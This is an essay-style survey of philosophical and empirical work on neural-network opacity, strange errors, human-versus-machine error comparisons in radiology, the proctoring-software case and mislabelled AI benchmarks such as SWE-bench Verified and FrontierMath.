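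To test whether a property makes a network opaque, Søgaard adds it to a simple model that people understand and checks whether the model becomes opaque. One such model is a small decision tree, which is a nested series of if-then questions. Another is a small Naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each feature occurs in each class of training examples and combines these frequencies as if the features were independent. He rejects the reverse test, removing the property from a network and checking whether people can then understand the network, because opacity may have several causes. Similarly, a book with an obscure subject and long sentences stays hard to read after an editor shortens the sentences.

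Continuity alone does not make a model opaque, since Naive Bayes computes with probabilities and people can follow it. Nonlinearity doesn't either, because decision trees are nonlinear, as are many tax systems, where the rate changes above a threshold. Søgaard chains two rules of this kind and shows that a reader can still work out the result, which is x for inputs up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 beyond. Instrumentality also fails to explain opacity. Physicists treat the product of volume and density as a single quantity, mass, and a decision tree that uses mass is no harder to understand. A critic may reply that the intermediate values in a network combine far more inputs in far more complicated ways, but Søgaard answers that this objection is about size.

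Size produces inference-opacity. One can explain why a model judged a 50-word film review positive by saying that four favourable words outweighed two unfavourable ones. For a 100-word review it may be eight against four, and for longer reviews the list becomes too long to hold in short-term memory. Likewise, no reader could follow a decision tree with a million nested questions. But size does not produce training-opacity, because each number in even a huge Naive Bayes model is a frequency that a person could work out from the training examples.

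Training-opacity comes from incrementality. A network with only two weights is easy to follow from input to output, but each weight may depend on millions of examples in an order that nobody recorded. Some incremental methods avoid this, such as ID5R, which builds a decision tree incrementally but guarantees the same tree whatever order the examples arrive in. Incrementality doesn't affect inference-opacity, because a network could in principle get the same weights from a random draw, without training, and it would be just as hard to follow.

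Søgaard considers whether the properties cause inference-opacity only in combination. He replies that other methods can also be large, instrumental and incremental, such as online random forests, which are collections of decision trees that change as new examples arrive. Small online random forests are easy to follow. He has found no small inference-opaque model in the literature and offers the "bold empirical hypothesis" that none exists, though he admits he cannot prove that size is the only cause.

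If he is right, making a network linear or discrete will not by itself make it transparent. Someone still has to find a smaller stand-in for it, and the smaller the stand-in, the more it leaves out and the less faithful it is. Engineers can prune 19 of every 20 weights with little loss of performance, but a network that started with a million weights still has 50,000. Addressing training-opacity requires a record of the training history. The mole firm could store the starting weights and the order of the photographs, but someone would then have to make sense of an enormous log.

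Søgaard raises a strong objection to Zerilli. He describes a rule that reports "confident" when a small model's probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. The rule is nonlinear, yet anyone can follow it. Zerilli himself classes random forests as intelligible, although they are not linear either. Still, describing the problem as one of "size" leaves out a difference that Zerilli noticed. In a linear model with a million inputs, an auditor can read off what one input contributes, whatever the others are. In a deep network, that contribution changes with the other inputs, so the auditor can't determine it by reading one weight at a time.

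A large model can still be understandable in individual cases. A balanced decision tree with a billion end points reaches any of them in about 30 questions, so a doctor could follow the path for one patient even though nobody could survey the whole tree. Søgaard's conclusion about size holds under his definition of inference-opacity, which concerns what experts can say "in general", but a patient asking about her own mole only needs an explanation of her case.

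### Representations without a human equivalent

Søgaard thinks every step inside a network can be inspected, but there are too many of them. In *Beyond Human*, Fazi (2021) suspects a deeper problem. She starts with AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, without records of human games. She then considers how a network learns to recognise a handwritten zero. A person might say that a zero resembles an upright oval, but the network relies on pixel patterns that no programmer would have picked out and that, in her view, no human could have.

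Fazi calls the human and computational ways of abstracting incommensurable. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend brought this term into the philosophy of science in 1962 to describe successive theories that have no common language or standard for comparing them. Fazi argues that two parties need some experience in common to communicate an abstraction, and that people have none in common with a computing machine. Researchers who try to translate a network's representations into human terms may therefore find that there is nothing to translate.

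The requirement of common experience is too strong. No one sees ultraviolet light as a bee does, yet biologists can describe the ultraviolet patterns on petals that bees respond to. Similarly, an engineer can display the 784 pixel weights of one middle unit in the digit reader as a picture and check whether it resembles a stroke. Kästner and Crook (2024) write that the way a network's internal structure maps inputs to outputs "often remains unknown", which describes a gap in present knowledge. Creel warns against giving up the search for transparency just because complete transparency is out of reach, since partial knowledge is often enough for a particular task.

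Fazi's wording allows for this reply. She writes that humans cannot express these abstractions "at present", and she follows Kuhn in distinguishing translation from interpretation, since people can come to understand a term even if their language has no equivalent for it. After seeing enough examples, a dermatologist might learn to recognise a pattern in moles that medicine has no word for. But some patterns may have no description shorter than the network's weights, which would be as hard to understand as the network itself. Research can reduce the opacity, but nobody knows by how much.

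### Reconstructing a failure

Engineers often learn how a machine works by investigating how it failed. Schliesser learned from George Smith, a philosopher and specialist in turbine failures, that aircraft makers plan for such investigations. Flight recorders store readings from the plane's instruments, and investigators reassemble the wreckage in hangars. This is reverse engineering, the reconstruction of a hidden structure from its visible effects. Schliesser fears that it is less fruitful with language models. When a model contributes to a disaster, investigators can establish what its output did, but they may not be able to tell which instructions or internal states led to that output, so people learn less from each error. He writes that language models have no equivalent of the flight recorder, and he wonders whether one is possible at reasonable cost.

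Part of a deep network's opacity depends on what records are kept. If a hospital stores the prompt, the model version and the random draws, an engineer can in principle run the model again, get the same output, and then change one thing at a time. Crash investigators cannot rerun an aircraft accident this way. But the model's record lacks traces that an expert can read. A metallurgist can infer how a crack grew from the surface of a broken turbine blade, while experts can so far infer little of this kind from a list of a million intermediate values. Schliesser does not rule out that later developments will make the steps easier to audit.

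Aviation engineers can also act without a full explanation of a crash. Smith and the historian Jed Buchwald point out that being unable to rule out a possible cause can be reason enough to guard against it. Similarly, if the mole network misses a melanoma and nobody can rule out that a ruler in the picture lowered the score, the clinic can crop the rulers out of all its photographs.

Organisations will more often respond by adding specialists, audits and procedures. Schliesser expects these to create their own opacity, because no executive can survey them either. Bureaucracies had this problem long before computers. A clinic that hires a firm to audit the network, for example, then has to decide whether to trust the audit.

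### Opacity and error

Opacity and error are logically independent. The barometer rule for predicting rain is transparent, but it is wrong on 15 per cent of days. The cosmology packages contained errors in code that a trained person could read. Conversely, a network with millions of weights that always chose the best move in noughts and crosses would be opaque but never wrong. Having or lacking an explanation therefore does not prove that an output is right or wrong.

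Opacity and error do the most harm together. Suppose the network is wrong about 50 of every 1,000 moles. The clinic can learn this error rate by testing the network, without understanding how it works. But to know which 50 are wrong, someone needs either a separate check on each result or some insight into how the network reached it. If the score were the total of a short list of points, the dermatologist would see that some came from the ruler in the photo and could discount the result.

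Such insight helps with only some errors. A forecaster who fully understands the barometer rule still cannot tell which "dry" forecasts will fail, because the reading does not contain that information. Transparency can show that the evidence is being used badly, but it does not reduce the Bayes error.

People can sometimes identify a network's doubtful outputs without understanding how it works inside. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, describe a network that stands in for part of a climate model. It was highly accurate in tests but could not handle sea-surface temperature increases of more than 4 kelvin. A climate scientist who knows this limit can check the temperature and set aside outputs beyond it. Such a check is harder for photographs of moles, which can differ from the training examples in countless ways, and no single measurement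 captures them all.

The clinic can separately check a flagged mole with a biopsy, which shows whether it was a melanoma. But a doctor who relies on the software has little reason to remove a mole that it has passed, so a melanoma the network misses may be discovered only after it has grown.

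## Should a network be judged as if it were a person?

A dermatologist who leaves a mole alone because software classified it as benign is treating the software rather like a colleague. People trust a colleague's word partly because of a good record and partly because they know the kinds of mistakes trained people make. A network can have an equally good record and still make different kinds of mistakes, so a standard that works for people may not work for it.

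### Human words for machines, machine words for humans

The 2023 work programme considers how words normally used for people can mislead when applied to networks. A person who has learned something can usually cope with new situations, but a network that has "learned" from examples may fail on cases unlike them. Someone who takes the word in its everyday sense will therefore trust the network on unfamiliar cases, where it is least reliable. Human words can also make a network look worse than it is. Bias in a person often goes with bad intentions, which an algorithm does not have, so a critic who hears that an algorithm is "biased" may look for malice when the cause is a gap in the training examples.

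Segessenmann and colleagues don't object to every human term applied to machines. Engineers have long said that a controller "seeks" a target value, and nobody concludes that it wants anything. But some people mean such words literally when they talk about language models. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, claimed that the company's model LaMDA was sentient.

Language models have passed the US bar examination. A person who passes will rarely make up a court case by accident, even if the examination doesn't test this, because in people the two abilities go together. If we say that both the person and the model "understand the law", we assume that the two abilities also go together in the model, but the examination result is no evidence for that.

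In their programme, Segessenmann and colleagues also object to people describing themselves as computers, with the brain as hardware and the mind as software. In Descartes' time, the usual comparisons were with organ pipes and the automata in the gardens of Versailles. Segessenmann and colleagues fear that such comparisons make people seem replaceable. The comparisons also lower the standard for machines. If "understanding" means no more than processing information towards a goal, a chatbot understands by definition, and nobody has to show that it can do the other things we expect of a person who understands.

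Both complaints rest on embodied cognition, a family of theories according to which thinking depends on a living body that has needs and acts in its surroundings. On this view, understanding hunger requires a body that needs food. A language model processes sentences about hunger, but nothing is at stake for it, just as a bus timetable contains departure times without knowing them. The programme adds an argument from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who held that knowing and seeing are abilities of a whole person or animal. He argued that anyone who ascribes them to a brain or an electrical system is imagining a little person inside who does the knowing.

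Functionalists reply that a state counts as understanding because of how it connects inputs, other states and behaviour, so a system with those connections would understand, whatever it was made of. Segessenmann and colleagues answer that this leaves out lived experience, though they acknowledge that this is highly contested.

On judging outputs, the two sides are closer than they seem. The accuracy of a network's mole score does not depend on whether the network has a body. But the functionalist standard is demanding, since what a system does includes what it would do in untested cases. Both sides can therefore refuse to infer understanding from a good test score. Embodied cognition adds a reason to expect gaps in a model's knowledge, because a model trained on text lacks whatever people know from bodily experience and never write down. Only testing can show how large these gaps are, and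 proponents of embodied cognition are themselves struck by how much knowledge of the world the texts seem to contain.

The claim that describing networks in human terms inflates trust also needs testing. The programme cites research on people who trust computers more than humans, but describes no experiment that varies only the wording. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) cites studies that found the opposite reaction, in which people responded much more negatively to unnatural mistakes and came to distrust algorithms. Someone who expects a network to act like a human colleague may therefore trust it too much before its first odd mistake and too little afterwards.

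### Accuracy joined to mystery

Researchers and journalists also praise networks in words few would use for a colleague, such as "magic" and "superhuman". In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) use the title phrase to describe talk that presents deep learning as beyond scientific explanation yet able to detect people's identities, emotions and character with unprecedented accuracy. The word "enchanted" alludes to the sociologist Max Weber, who called modern life disenchanted because people believed they could, in principle, master everything by calculation. Deep networks work entirely by calculation, yet the computer scientist Stuart Russell has called their success "a kind of magic". Campolo and Crawford think such talk is more than marketing because people use it when the systems work.

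Campolo and Crawford's first case is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game left him speechless, and a reporter for *Wired* called the move beautiful and wrote of machine genius. Campolo and Crawford object that AlphaGo was only doing mathematical optimisation on a scale far beyond human play. That is true, but it does not explain why the move was good, so part of the mystery was real. The mystery was also harmless, because the rules of Go determine who has won.

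Adversarial examples are more harmful. In the best-known case, a change invisible to people led a network to label a panda a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", which reported the case, concludes that a model can label test images correctly without truly understanding its task. Campolo and Crawford treat such failures as the darker side of the predictive power that people admire.

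The third case is a 2018 study in which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University inferred sexual orientation from faces. They took photographs from a US dating website whose users had stated their orientation. Online workers cleaned the collection and removed every face that was not white. A deep network turned each face into 4,096 numbers, and a simpler statistical model used those numbers to classify the person. Campolo and Crawford report that the model was right for 81 per cent of the men and 71 per cent of the women, while human judges recruited online were right for 61 and 54 per cent. Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain more information about orientation than the human brain can perceive, and they suggested prenatal hormones as a possible cause.

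The percentages do not support such a broad conclusion. People choose their dating photographs, so the model may have relied on grooming, lighting or pose instead of anatomy. The results from one group of online workers are also little evidence of human ability in general. Campolo and Crawford mainly object that the accuracy figure took the place of a causal explanation. It also drew attention away from whether anyone should judge sexuality from faces at all, given that some countries outlaw homosexuality.

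Enchantment can shield a system's makers from accountability. If the system does harm, they can say nobody could have foreseen it because nobody understands the system. If someone asks for reasons, they can present the lack of reasons as a necessary tradeoff for superhuman accuracy. People the system has misclassified cannot tell which choice to dispute, because the talk of genius hides the fact that somebody chose the categories and the photographs.

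Later research has weakened the first excuse. Researchers have documented adversarial examples for more than a decade, so a firm that sells an image classifier today can hardly claim surprise when a small change fools it. The rest of the argument does not depend on ignorance, since people could still ask why anyone should build Wang and Kosinski's model even if engineers could explain every step of it. Campolo and Crawford doubted that better explanations would break the spell, since these often come only after the harm and may mean nothing to the person affected. Their evidence has a gap, because they quote scientists and reporters to show how people talk but do not trace a case in which such talk spared a maker from liability.

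### Strange errors

An expert group of the European Union has made "trustworthy AI" an official goal. The philosophers Rathkopf and Heinrichs think the goal is misconceived. On one account of trust between people, if you trust someone with your car, you assume that she wants to take good care of it, and not only for her own benefit. On another, trusting people makes them more willing to trust you in return. Present models have no good will and cannot trust anyone, so it makes no sense to call them trustworthy on either account. The philosopher Thi Nguyen has proposed an account that also fits objects, in which trust is an unquestioning attitude. A climber, for example, trusts a rope by not thinking about it. People could take this attitude to a network, but anyone who chose or regulated one without questioning it would be negligent.

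A defender of the goal can answer that "trustworthy" means only that a model's outputs give people good reason for belief, and that error rates measure how good the reason is. Rathkopf and Heinrichs deny that error rates fully measure this. Suppose an oncologist and a model disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy, and the oncologist gets 950 of 1,000 judgements right while the model gets 990 right. If only the counts matter, the model's answer has stronger support. Against this, they cite a thought experiment by Humphreys in which a man called Roger identifies pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Anyone who learned this would start to doubt his other answers too, however rare his errors.

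We seldom need to ask what kinds of error a human expert makes, because we make the same kinds ourselves. We can't assume that a network's errors will be like ours. Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an error strange if it results from an input change that people would not notice or would think irrelevant, and if people would find the answer radically wrong. Such errors can occur without an attacker, as with the photographs in ImageNet-A, which were selected because networks get them badly wrong. For a medical case, Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine a model that sorts brain images into hundreds of conditions and reports meningitis in a patient who has a tumour.

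Their argument works best where a model has many possible answers, and the chemotherapy example fits it poorly. They admit that a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question perhaps cannot be radical. If the oncologist and the model had judged the same 1,000 patients, the model would have been right in at least five of every six disagreements, whichever patients each got wrong. The oncologist would need some reason to think this patient was unlike the others before overruling the model.

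The kind of error matters more when some errors do more harm than others. The oncologist makes 50 errors per thousand patients and the model makes 10, so the model does more harm overall only if its average error is more than five times as harmful. Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that nobody can accurately quantify how much support a model gives to a belief. But they have shown only that counting errors is not enough, since one can also weight each error by the harm it does. However, nobody can assign a weight to a kind of error that has not appeared yet.

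Humphreys suggested limiting strangeness directly by having scientists agree on a measure of how far an answer lies from the truth and rely only on models that never exceed a certain distance. Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that testing cannot guarantee that a model will stay within that limit. The rule might also exclude an accurate but occasionally strange model in favour of one that makes more errors of a familiar kind. They hold that engineers are to blame only for ignoring that strange errors happen, not for failing to foresee a particular one. They therefore want compensation that does not depend on finding someone at fault.

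### Mistakes that follow real patterns

Engineers would need a theory of where strange errors come from in order to foresee them. Buckner (2020) calls for such a theory in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, but he doubts that the odd answers are simply nonsense. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 showed that some of the patterns that cause networks to misclassify adversarial images, which have been altered to produce errors, also help them classify ordinary ones. Networks trained only on adversarial images did well on ordinary photographs that they had not seen before. When the researchers instead removed from the training images the features that people cannot recognise, the networks made fewer errors on adversarial images but became less accurate on ordinary ones. Researchers had previously assumed that the errors came from memorised noise, meaning accidental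 quirks of the training examples, but noise would not help networks classify new images.

But a useful pattern need not belong to the thing in the picture. It may be an artifact, a by-product of the method. A lens flare, for example, reveals where a light source is, although its shape comes largely from the lens. Buckner used to cycle through a German forest where the flickering sunlight reliably gave him a visual migraine, which he saw as a jagged arc. The arc was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest. The odd features a network detects may be artifacts like this arc, or they may be real, like the plumage colours that some birds see and most people cannot. Buckner leaves open which are artifacts, and adds that the answer depends partly on purpose, since a film director may want lens flares.

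Buckner connects the problem with a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so we cannot tell from observations alone which word to use in predictions. W. V. Quine's answer was that evolution has shaped people to notice similarities that helped their ancestors survive. A network has no such ancestry and may extend patterns that no person would. In fields where people's instincts are poor, their surprise at a network's output is therefore weak evidence that the output is wrong. In protein folding, the network AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins, and Buckner speculates that patterns people cannot grasp may have helped it.

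He suggests several ways to identify artifacts. Engineers can find out which design choices produce which features, as they did when they traced checkerboard patterns in generated images to one setting of the network. They can also check whether very different methods find the same feature, or change a suspected pattern and see what happens. If changing a pattern in a protein makes it fold differently, the pattern is probably real. Curing Buckner's migraine, by contrast, would not have changed anything in the forest.

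*The strangest error*, a blog post from HLRS, the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, argues that no theory of strange errors is possible. Such a theory would have to predict, without running a network, which patterns it will pick up, and that would amount to solving Goodman's riddle in general. This standard is too high. The explanation of the checkerboards covers only one kind of artifact, but engineers could still use it to reduce those artifacts. People can also anticipate some odd answers. In experiments by Zhou and Firestone, which Buckner describes, people looked at nonsense images that fool networks and chose the label they thought a computer would give. For most of the images, they guessed correctly more often than chance.

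### Do people face a lower standard?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A loan officer may decide within seconds whether she likes an applicant, and research suggests that prejudicial press coverage affects judges much as it affects jurors. Both can later give reasons that have little to do with what influenced them. We accept an explanation such as "he fled the last time he got bail" from a judge without asking for a record of her brain activity, and Zerilli and his co-authors think explanations at this level should be enough from a machine too.

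They criticise a House of Lords committee that in 2018 called it unacceptable to use any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. Such a rule could exclude a more accurate system even though the people it would assist cannot fully explain their decisions either. Psychologists have studied why this double standard seems natural. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

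Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, and if so, the demand for more transparency is mistaken. He disputes the second, arguing that human decisions come from hidden processes that evolved slowly and work in much the same way in everyone, so we know roughly what to expect. Networks differ in their data, design and goals, and they change fast. Prejudiced people discriminate in predictable ways, but a network may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard and specify two kinds of situation that justify it.

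Hill has a point, but it supports stricter testing, which is not the demand that Zerilli and his co-authors reject. If a network's errors are unfamiliar, a hospital should test it on more varied cases than it would use for a newly qualified doctor. Explaining one output reveals little about errors that have not yet occurred. One can therefore insist on stricter tests for machines than for people while asking both for the same kind of reasons.

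Hill also offers no data on how much human and machine errors differ. Recent studies of language models have mixed results. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), researchers gave people and 46 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, everyday reasoning problems in pairs that differed only in context or framing. The changes affected the accuracy of people and models in similar ways. The researchers also checked whether some of the supposedly human participants were language models, which would have inflated the similarity.

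*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) covers 651 human errors and 2,138 model errors on grid puzzles. The researchers wrote each modelled error as a small program and had a language model sort the programs into seven categories. People and models had similar error profiles, but the order of the puzzles affected models less, and less consistently. The result depends on the language model's sorting, which might miss differences that people would notice.

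Finer measurements show larger differences between models and people. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) gave models a standard test of human memory, repeating lists of digits. Two methods of restricting a model's memory brought the length of list it could recall closer to a person's. But even when models and people failed on the same list, they often made different types of mistake. For instance, the effect of one wrong digit on the chance of getting the next one wrong differed between models and people.

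### A radiologist and a model with the same error rate

Suppose a radiologist and a model each misread 50 of the same 1,000 scans. If they misread the same 50, the model adds nothing as a second reader. If they misread different ones and each scan requires a yes-or-no answer, every error causes a disagreement that somebody can check.

Researchers measure this overlap with error consistency, written κ:

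κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two readers "agree" on a scan here if both are right or both are wrong. κ is 0 when their errors overlap no more than chance would produce, and 1 when they err on exactly the same scans. Two readers who are each right on 95 per cent of 1,000 scans would agree on 90.5 per cent by chance. If 20 of each reader's 50 errors fall on the same scans, they agree on 94 per cent, and κ is about 0.37. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and image classifiers on distorted images, so their errors overlapped more than chance predicts but far from completely.

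*A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection* reports nearly equal error rates for radiologists and a model that judged how deeply tumours had grown. The percentages imply 46 cases, of which the radiologists misjudged 8 and the model 9. The radiologists overstated the depth in seven of their errors, perhaps out of caution, whereas the model overstated it in four and understated it in five. The radiologists' report therefore deserved more weight for a patient who wanted to know whether her tumour might be worse than reported.

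The radiologists and the model agreed in 35 cases and were right in 33 of them. If all these counts refer to the same 46 cases, both were wrong in four, and κ is about 0.35. This value is imprecise because there are so few cases. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) examines this general problem with such comparisons.

Human errors are sometimes stranger than a model's. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* compares 210 breast cancers that a model missed with 154 that human readers missed. Masses made up about 41 per cent of each group, but experts rated 26 per cent of the cancers that people missed as very visible in retrospect, compared with 17 per cent of those the model missed. A patient who saw the images afterwards might find the human misses harder to forgive.

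The model did worse on an unusual group of patients. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* concerns children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare disease that makes bones brittle. At least five radiologists disagreed with the model in 86 instances, and they were right in 76. Fifty-two of the model's 76 errors were missed fractures. Its error rate on ordinary patients would have been a poor guide to its performance on these children. Radiologists would need to be tested on the same children to know how much their own error rate had changed.

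An error's strangeness matters less than whether somebody can notice it. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* used 3,902 scans to test three programs that look for bleeding in the brain. At least one program found eight bleeds that both radiologists had missed, and the programs' false alarms were often easy for people to dismiss. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, another study of brain bleeds, AI services raised 293 false alarms, while radiologists who had seen the AI results raised only 4 on the same scans.

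Misses are harder to notice, as with the moles that the clinic's software clears. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, which grades errors on chest and abdominal scans by clinical importance, lists 20 major errors by the AI. All 20 were misses, and eight were of liver lesions.

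## Who decides what counts as an error?

The researchers who counted 20 major errors on chest and abdominal scans first had to decide which findings were clinically important. A different grading of the same outputs would have given a different count. Scholars in science studies claim more broadly that anyone who calls something an error is judging a whole arrangement of people, data, rules and machines, of which the program is only one part.

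Mike Ananny, a communication scholar at the University of Southern California, argues in *Seeing Like an Algorithmic Error* (2022) that people make algorithmic errors rather than find them. He accepts that something went wrong, but somebody has to choose how much of the system to examine, and that choice determines what the error was, who caused it and what would count as a repair. *From Bias to Repair* (Lin and Jackson, 2023) describes such choices from fieldwork at a government institution and a non-profit organisation. Data scientists there used errors as opportunities to work with labellers and subject experts, and an error could raise or lower a person's standing in the project.

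### An exam supervised by software

Ananny's main case comes from his own university, which moved its teaching online in March 2020. Students took timed exams at home, monitored by remote proctoring software instead of a person in the room. Such software locks the computer to one window, records keystrokes, and uses the camera and microphone to detect voices, head movements and wandering eyes. It flags whatever resembles the patterns its makers associate with cheating. The makers stress that the software does not decide who cheated, since teachers investigate the flags.

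The university asked a task force that included Ananny whether the software treated students of colour differently. The task force confirmed that its face detection had a higher error rate for dark-skinned students than for light-skinned ones. The vendor advised students of colour to put a light in front of their faces and keep their heads still. It also promised an update to improve accuracy but would not let the university have the improvement independently verified.

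The task force then tried to locate the fault. The narrowest answer was the face detector and the data behind it. Another possibility was the software's requirement for a silent room with no movement. The university had always provided such rooms on campus, but students in crowded homes, who the task force suspected were often poorer, could not. The fault could also lie in the investigations, because teachers who repeatedly saw a supposedly neutral program flag Black students might start to believe it. Before that, nobody at the university had asked about error rates when buying the licence, the vendor had not disclosed them, and competing firms used the same datasets and designs. Finally, the university depended financially on large classes with standardised exams, which need cheap supervision.

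In January 2021 the provost accepted the task force's recommendation to stop using the program, Respondus Monitor, and offered teachers help with the change. The task force had recommended this mainly because the program was unreliable. The university kept its plagiarism detectors and large classes, left teachers free to supervise students in other ways, and took no position on discriminatory machine learning. Ananny lists other options, such as dropping all automated surveillance of students, shrinking classes until teachers could assess students without it, or relying on an honour code. He regrets the narrow reasoning because a vendor could respond with a program that monitors students of every skin colour equally well.

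The narrow decision had advantages that he mentions only briefly. It freed every student from the face detector before the task force had found any evidence of actual harm. A campaign against large classes would have taken years, and the task force had no authority over them. A wider view of an error reveals more causes, but it also involves more people, each of whom can say that fixing it is someone else's job.

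Ananny also compares how people explain errors. If a firm blames a biased dataset, the remedy is more data, and nobody asks whether the system should exist. If it blames the user, nobody asks about the firm's own settings. When the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face recognition software to compare members of Congress with arrest photographs, the software wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that the group had misused the software, partly by ignoring the recommended threshold, the similarity score above which the software reports a match. Ananny asks who chose the default threshold. A firm can also present errors as a necessary step towards a better product. Ananny thinks Tesla did this when it defended aggressive driving modes. Other drivers then become part of an experiment they never agreed to join.

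These explanations are evidence of how people respond to errors, not of what caused the errors. A firm could give any of the three for the same false match, and only a test could show which is true.

### From the law of error to loss

In the technical sense, an error is a distance from a label. In *Loss*, a history of error in statistics and machine learning, Campolo (2025) describes this idea as fairly recent. Eighteenth-century astronomers got different values when they measured a star's position several times. They learned to treat the differences as errors around one true but unknown position, and to combine the values instead of picking the one they trusted most. Around 1800, Adrien-Marie Legendre proposed choosing the estimate that minimizes the sum of the squared errors. Carl Friedrich Gauss and Pierre-Simon Laplace connected this method with the bell curve, which some of their contemporaries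 took for a law of nature.

The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet found that measurements of human bodies and the number of crimes followed curves similar to those of errors in astronomical measurements. He treated the average as a real type, much like the true position of a star, and deviations from it as imperfections. But a population has no true height, in the sense that a star has a true position, from which its tall members deviate. Later statisticians saw these differences as real variation. Campolo, like other historians, regards the episode as a warning because a method for handling faulty measurements had become a standard for people.

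Frank Rosenblatt, who designed an early neural network called the perceptron in the late 1950s, used "error" in another sense, to mean the difference between a network's response and the desired response. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to pass such errors backwards through a network with middle layers, so that training can adjust every weight. The digit reader's loss combines the two traditions. It squares errors, as Legendre did, but measures them from a label somebody wrote down rather than from an unknown truth.

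Campolo acknowledges that engineers mostly treat this loss as a quantity to minimise, but he argues that it also sets a norm, because whoever specifies the desired output decides how the model ought to behave. Public rankings extend the norm by turning a score on a task into evidence of a capability. Campolo calls this a "politics of tasks", in contrast to Quetelet's politics of normal types. In *Why We Should Take Errors Seriously in the Age of AI*, a January 2026 blog post, he adds that people now use error rates to draw and redraw the line between what humans and models can do.

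Even calculating error requires a judgement about how much large errors matter compared with small ones. Five measurements of the same length might be 10, 10, 11, 12 and 17 centimetres. If the loss is the square of each error, the best single estimate is 12, with a total loss of 34 against 39 for an estimate of 11. If the loss is the size of each error, ignoring its sign, 11 is better, with a total of 9 against 10. Both calculations are correct, but squaring gives more weight to the one large miss. A designer has to choose between the two losses before training starts.

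### When the label is wrong

If an error is defined only as an output that differs from the label, a correct output counts as an error when the label is wrong. In 2026, audits of two tests for the most capable models found far higher shares of faulty items than the 2021 study of label errors had estimated for ten older test sets.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems in which a model repairs real software and test programs check the repair. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems, about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. Since the audit covered 27.6 per cent of the set, at least 16 per cent of all the problems are faulty. The true share may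 be higher, but the 59.4 per cent figure can't be applied to the unaudited problems, because faulty tests will be most common among problems that good models fail.

The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This tends to raise scores, while test cases that reject correct solutions lower them, so one can't tell from a score alone whether it is too high or too low. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measures coding ability. OpenAI had an interest in the matter because its own models are scored on it, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

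FrontierMath is Epoch AI's own test of very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of them. Where the recorded answer was wrong, a model that found the right one had received no credit.

These audits support the science-studies claim up to a point. People wrote the tests, and for a long time developers ranked models by them without noticing how many were faulty. But the auditors could identify wrong labels only by comparing them with something else, such as a working program or a mathematical argument, so an error must be more than disagreement with a label.

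An auditor has no way to check some labels. In *The Nooscope manifested*, an essay that compares machine learning to an optical instrument, Pasquinelli and Joler (2020) describe how ImageNet's makers took millions of pictures from the web and categories from WordNet, a dictionary of related words. Online workers then sorted hundreds of pictures a minute for a few cents per task. One category for photographs of people was "failure, loser, nonstarter, unsuccessful person". Even more careful workers could not have applied that label correctly, because a photograph cannot show whether someone is a failure. A model that reproduced the label perfectly would have an error rate of zero, and the only sensible repair is to delete the category.

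### Aberrations that belong to the method

The political geographer Louise Amoore questions whether "error" is the right word even when the labels are sound. In *Cloud Ethics* (2020), as quoted by Ananny, she describes apparent errors and aberrations as "integral to the algorithm's form of being" and intrinsic to its ability to experiment and generate.

The digit reader supports part of Amoore's view. It uses the same weights for every digit, so changing them to correct one misread image may make it misread others. Reading handwriting that was not in the training set requires going beyond the examples, and a program that does so will sometimes be wrong. Amoore's view conflicts with that of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, which describes them as "unforeseen". On her account, people can foresee that aberrations will occur, though not which ones.

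Her claim doesn't cover every mistake a system makes. If a software library blurs the edge of a mole before the network scores it, a programmer can correct the library without changing the network's weights. An institution can also keep mistakes inherent in a method out of a clinic or an exam by declining to use the method there.

Pasquinelli and Joler trace a different fault to the logic of machine learning. A statistical model compresses past examples into patterns, so it may not recognise something that appears for the first time, which they call the "undetection of the new". Their examples include a fresh metaphor and an unfamiliar object on the road that might be a pedestrian or a plastic bag. A model that predicts or generates has a matching fault, the "regeneration of the old". They write that the result is a "dictatorship of the past" over the present.

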